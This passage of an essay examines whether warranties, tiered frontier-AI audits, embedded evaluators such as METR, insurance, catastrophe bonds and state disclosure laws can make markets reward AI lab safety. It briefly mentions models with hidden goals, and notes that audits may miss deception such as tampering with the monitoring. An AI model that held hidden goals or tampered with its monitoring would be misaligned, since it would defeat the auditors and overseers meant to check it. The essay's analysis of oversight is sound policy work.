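Frontier AI is closer to the lower rows than to the first. Nobody knows how to prove that a model has no hidden goals, so a lab's silence about them reveals very little. Publishing the evidence behind a safety claim can also reveal secrets to rivals or help attackers, which gives even a careful lab a legitimate reason to keep quiet. Customers also have to understand what a lab publishes, and in Erlei and colleagues' experiment many people made poor use of scores that identified every good system. Finally, a lab doesn't lose customers by staying silent about risks they don't care about. A firm that will never be a victim of fraud, for example, has little reason to penalize a lab for saying nothing about it.

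### A promise to pay

A warranty requires less of the customer. Suppose a failure costs the customer $100. A careful lab's model fails 1% of the time, and a careless lab's fails 5% of the time. Being careful costs an extra $3 per customer, and customers can't tell the labs apart. Now suppose a lab can offer a warranty that pays $100 for each failure.

| Cost per customer of offering the warranty | Careful lab | Careless lab |
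|---|---|---|
| Extra care | $3 | $0 |
| Expected payments | $1 | $5 |
| Total | $4 | $5 |

If customers will pay between $4 and $5 more for a model with a warranty, the careful lab makes money by offering one and the careless lab would lose money. Customers can then pick the careful lab without knowing how it trains its models. The careless lab also has a reason to take more care, since that would make the warranty cheaper to offer.

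The warranty works because care costs the lab only $3 and reduces its expected payments by $4. If the warranty paid less than $75 per failure, or if customers noticed and proved fewer than three quarters of the failures, the lab would lose money by taking care. The labs' standard contracts promise no accuracy and cap most claims at a year's fees, so they fall well short of these thresholds. Even a generous warranty wouldn't work for errors that customers don't notice, because they wouldn't claim for them. A full warranty can also make customers careless. A company that gets $100 for every bad letter has less reason to read its letters before sending them.

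Some AI providers have resorted to unlimited indemnities to keep up their sales, according to *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025).

But a warranty covers only the parties to the contract. Suppose each failure also costs a stranger $200, and care costs $6 instead of $3. Care would then prevent $12 of harm per customer, but it would still save the lab only $4 in payments, so the lab would stay careless.

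A promise to pay damages is worth no more than the assets behind it. Lawyers call a firm "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the damages it owes. Suppose a lab with $50 billion in assets has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $1 trillion disaster. The expected harm is $1 billion a year, but the lab's own expected loss is only $50 million because it can't lose more than it owns. A safeguard that costs $200 million a year and halves the risk would prevent $500 million of expected harm a year. It would save the lab only $25 million, so the lab won't build it, even if every victim would win in court.

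A disaster of that size is plausible. Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, cites an estimate that the coronavirus pandemic cost the US about $16 trillion, and notes that experts and the industry have warned that frontier AI could help bioterrorists.

### Four depths of audit

An audit gives customers information about a model, rather than a way to recover losses as a warranty does. It can also save a lot of repeated work. If 1,000 companies each spent $20,000 testing the same model, they would spend $20 million in total, and none of them would see the lab's training records or unreleased models. An auditor could examine both once and share the conclusion with everyone.

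Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose in *Frontier AI Auditing* that outside experts with deep access to confidential information should verify labs' safety and security claims and judge their practices against relevant standards. They describe four levels of assurance and give cost estimates, which they call very uncertain.

| Assurance | Length | What the auditor can use | What the auditor can still miss | Cost |
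|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of the model, with safeguards on or off, and a few internal documents | Anything the lab conceals, and gaps between its documents and its practice | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| Moderate | Months | Samples of training records, safety documents, interviews with staff, partial access to the model's internal workings | Undisclosed training runs and sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
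| High | Years | All models, training data, processes and relevant staff | Extremely sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| Very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, surprise inspections, several independent teams | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

According to the January 2026 paper, auditors could already do the first level and would probably be able to do the second by the middle of that year. The paper recommended limited assurance as a minimum for all frontier AI and moderate assurance as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. The top two levels still needed research.

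A buyer should therefore ask how deep an audit went. After a limited audit, the auditor might report that three weeks of testing found no evidence that a model can reliably help with new kinds of cyberattack. That is useful, but the auditor has taken most of the lab's claims on trust. In a moderate audit, the auditor repeats some of the lab's own tests, which can expose a lab that published only its best results, and confirms that the audited model is the one the lab sells.

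Hidden goals remain a problem at every level of audit. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that even a high-assurance audit can't rule out unknown weaknesses in the best alignment techniques. An auditor with complete access could truthfully report that a lab had taken every known precaution when its model still had a hidden goal.

An audit's conclusions may also become misleading within days or weeks, because labs keep changing their models and the software around them. A buyer's own trials likewise lose their value when a new version arrives. Brundage and colleagues want audit certificates to lapse automatically when something important changes.

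The fees are small for a large lab. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million about every eight minutes. A new lab with revenue of $20 million a year would spend 5% of its revenue on a $1 million audit, so requiring moderate assurance from every company could protect established labs from new competitors. Brundage and colleagues ask for it only from the most advanced companies, which avoids much of this problem.

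### When a company pays its own auditor

The Indian state of Gujarat requires many factories to have an outside auditor measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment on 473 plants there, run with the state's environmental regulator. About half the plants chose and paid their own auditors, as usual. For the other half, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other technicians repeated some of the measurements to check them, and in the second year auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

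Under the usual system, auditors reported that 7% of plants broke the limit for particulates, a common air pollutant. Independent measurements found that 59% did. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant met the limit, and the plants they audited cut their pollution by about a fifth of a standard deviation. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the change in how auditors were paid.

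The bias could be harder to catch in AI. Anyone with the right equipment can measure a chimney's emissions again, which is how the false reading was found, but there is no equivalent way to recheck whether a model has a hidden goal.

Brundage and colleagues want auditors' payment not to depend on their findings, but they don't think this is enough, because an auditor may still believe that future work or access depends on a favourable report. They call for progress by the end of 2026 towards systems in which auditors don't depend on money from the companies they audit. At the high level of assurance, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit.

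### Evaluators inside the labs

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to having "embedded evaluators", outsiders who work inside a lab with access similar to an employee's. They can watch a model being trained, follow decisions about it and talk to the people who make them. Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) that Accenture, a consulting firm, would do some of this work. Each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for it.

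The arrangement has the same weakness as Gujarat's. Anthropic pays for the work directly, though it said in the same announcement that the money should come from pooled or government funds, which don't exist yet (Stanciuc 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. A large customer has good reason to look for faults that would hurt customers but less reason to look for harm to outsiders, and a firm that helps other companies adopt AI may not want to alarm them.

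METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, is further from Anthropic financially. Donations fund METR, though labs give it free tokens and access to their models. Elizabeth Barnes of METR wrote in a forum post that it had not accepted payment from frontier labs for running evaluations. Anthropic announced in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026) reports that six researchers got company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed in advance, such as customer data. METR can comment publicly on whether a redaction was justified.

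METR published two assessments on 5 November. The first, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's own AI research and development. Anthropic could redact any non-public information, a broader right than the one Сизов describes. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it did not want to speed up other developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions about risk and describe the kinds of evidence that were missing.

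The second was METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. Five days later, Anthropic's amended prospectus said the company had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models, so METR's review may not have prompted the statement.

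No customer could have learned this from a pilot, but it isn't clear how a customer should use it. A bank that reads both assessments learns that informed outsiders considered the risk low and disagreed with Anthropic about a warning sign. But the bank can't compare Anthropic with a rival unless someone has examined the rival in the same depth.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it is too small and too close to Anthropic socially, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some lab staff. Gyges thinks an accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. So an evaluator that takes no fee is not necessarily independent, although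 METR's willingness to publish an awkward disagreement counts in its favour.

Other labs are further behind. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, considers the assessors credible partners but thinks the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that Altman pledged in September. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if the evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a lab's decisions. A weak evaluation could do harm by persuading customers to drop their own checks.

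### What an insurer could charge for

An insurer has its own money at stake, so it has a reason to find out how careful a lab is. Suppose a lab wants cover against lawsuits that would cost $1 billion. If the chance of such a loss is 1% a year for a careful lab and 5% for a careless one, the premiums would be at least $10 million and $50 million. The careless lab could save $40 million a year by becoming careful, provided the insurer could see the change. If the insurer charged both labs $30 million, neither could lower its premium by being careful.

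Insurance can also make a firm less careful, because someone else now pays for its accidents, a problem economists call moral hazard. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) examines when insurers reduce harm despite moral hazard. They can inspect a firm, set conditions for cover, leave the firm to pay part of each loss, and refuse to pay if it was grossly negligent. Trout finds that these tools have more room to reduce harm where a firm's incentives were poor to begin with, for example because it couldn't pay for a disaster or was overconfident. They have much less room where a product hurts its own buyers, because market pressure from those buyers already gives the firm a reason to be careful.

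Insurers have improved safety before. According to Trout, American car insurers funded crash ratings and lobbied for airbags. Insurers also had very little data when they priced nuclear accidents, but their estimate of one serious incident in every 400 years of a reactor's operation turned out to be about right. A government report from the same period estimated one in every 20,000 years.

The AI insurance market is at an early stage. Trout reported in January 2026 that some insurers had begun to exclude AI risks from their ordinary policies, while start-ups such as Armilla AI, Testudo and Vouch competed to offer dedicated cover. Much of their business comes from young AI companies whose corporate customers don't yet trust them, and proof of insurance can reassure those customers. Trout works for another such start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, but completed the research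 before joining it.

An insurance exclusion is a much cruder signal than a premium because it applies equally to users of careful and careless labs. A deployer that discovers its policy no longer covers AI has a new reason to question the lab about reliability, but the exclusion would reward care only if the insurer restored cover for those who met a safety standard.

Pricing AI risk is hard because last year's losses are a poor guide to the risks of next year's models. Trout thinks insurers can cope by attacking the models in tests, as insurers against hacking now scan their customers' systems continuously. Even a rough premium based on a lab's size would make the lab pay more as it took on more risk. The legal scholars Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff doubt that insurers will price AI cover in ways that make firms safer. Trout concedes that experience with hacking insurance partly supports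 their view. After some attacks, insurers supplied lawyers who kept outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, in case the findings became evidence of negligence. This protected the insurer from claims but did not make another attack less likely.

### Losses too large to insure

Insurers prefer accidents that happen independently. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 companies, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a given year. If their accidents are unrelated, the insurer expects to pay $10 million a year and will almost never pay more than $20 million. If all the companies rely on the same model and fail together, the expected payment is still $10 million, but the insurer has a 1% chance of owing $1 billion, so it must either keep a huge reserve or refuse to cover them.

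Trout reports that OpenAI and Anthropic were already unable to buy enough insurance, even for lawsuits over harms much smaller than the catastrophes experts warn about. Cover can also disappear quickly, as terrorism insurance did after the attacks of September 2001 cost insurers $32.5 billion and many limited their cover or left the market. Lenders often required terrorism cover, so major construction projects and commercial aviation stalled, and the government had to step in.

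Investors could carry some of the risk instead. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, which already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. Investors put money into a fund, and a lab pays them interest. If a defined disaster happens, some or all of the fund pays for the damage. The article estimates that investors would want 10% to 14% interest if the expected loss were 2% a year. Each lab's rate would also depend on an independent index of its safety practices.

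If five labs each paid $10 million a year, the fund would hold about $350 million to $500 million. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack cost roughly $10 billion, so the fund would have covered at most 5% of it. The reward for safety would also be small at first. A lab with $100 million of cover that cut its rate from 14% to 10% would save $4 million a year, far too little to pay for the $200 million safeguard in the earlier example. According to the article, the market could grow to $3–5 billion within years if regulators required such cover, more companies took part and investors became more confident. An AI disaster might also lower AI companies' share prices, so investors who held both the bonds and those shares would lose money on both at once.

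Trout prefers a mutual, an insurer that the labs would own together. Each lab would have a reason to watch the others, because it would help pay for their accidents, and the mutual could fund safety research that no single lab wants to pay for. American nuclear operators have an insurer of this kind. But Trout doesn't expect labs to form one without government pressure. The largest companies can insure themselves through subsidiaries, which does nothing to restrain them and leaves smaller rivals exposed or paying very high premiums.

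And no insurance gives anyone a reason to prevent human extinction by threatening a payout, since nobody would be left to collect.

### Can standard disclosure make markets reward safety?

Tomei and colleagues think audits, warranties and insurance would work better if labs disclosed information about risk in a standard form. They see AI risk as a market failure, because firms don't properly measure the private costs of AI or price its externalities. With comparable information, insurers could set premiums, auditors could check claims, purchasing departments could set requirements and investors could compare companies. Safer labs would then find it easier to sell their models and raise money.

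They express a cautious buyer's valuation as

value = *E* − λσ

where *E* is the expected financial return, σ is how much the return could vary, and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes risk. Suppose two models would each earn a company $1 million a year on average, but the return varies by $200,000 with one and $600,000 with the other. If λ is 0.5, they are worth $900,000 and $700,000. A company that knew both figures would pay up to $200,000 more for the steadier model. A company that knew only the average would pay the same for either.

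The formula also shows a limit of the argument, because *E* counts only the buyer's own returns unless someone chooses to include harm to others. A fraud victim's losses appear in neither *E* nor σ, so better information about them wouldn't change the price. Tomei and colleagues present markets as a complement to regulation and do not claim that market forces alone can adequately protect society. They think policymakers may have to help build the markets.

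### The laws these devices need

A warranty is useful only if a court will enforce it, and published figures are reliable only if labs are penalized for lying. Liability insurance depends on the law even more, because a lab has no liability to insure unless the law makes it compensate the people it harms.

Three US states have begun to require some of the information that buyers, auditors and insurers lack. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026) and Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describe the main duties.

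| Law | In force from | What it requires of large developers |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | January 2026 | Published safety frameworks, incident reports within 15 days, protection for whistleblowers |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Published safety frameworks, reports of critical safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois's SB 315 | January 2027 | Similar duties, plus an independent audit every year from 2028 |

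Rules like these stop a lab from hiding among those that simply chose not to publish. Incident reports could also give insurers some of the loss data they need and make careless labs more likely to be caught. A mandatory annual audit is harder to skip in a bad year than a voluntary one, but it could still produce false passes like Gujarat's if labs choose and pay auditors who want to be hired again.

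The New York law applies only to developers with annual revenue above $500 million, which exempts small entrants. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, equal to eight minutes of Anthropic's revenue, so a large lab is likely to worry more about the publicity than the fine.

Governments can also be buyers. Brundage and colleagues want public bodies to require audits of the AI they purchase, with the strictest rules in areas such as health and defence. A health service that refused to buy unaudited models would give labs a commercial reason to accept audits, though a legislature or ministry would still be setting the rule, rather than the market.

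Reporting an incident doesn't compensate the people it harms. Trout argues for making developers liable for certain catastrophes without proof of negligence, citing workers' compensation as a precedent. After American states made employers clearly liable for workplace injuries in the 1910s, insurers sent inspectors and safety engineers into factories, and injury rates fell by half between 1926 and 1945. Because a lab even then couldn't pay damages beyond its assets, Trout suggests that governments could also require labs to carry catastrophe insurance and forbid them from insuring through their own subsidiaries. The price of every token would then include part of the premium, so customers would pay to protect strangers whether or not they cared about doing so.
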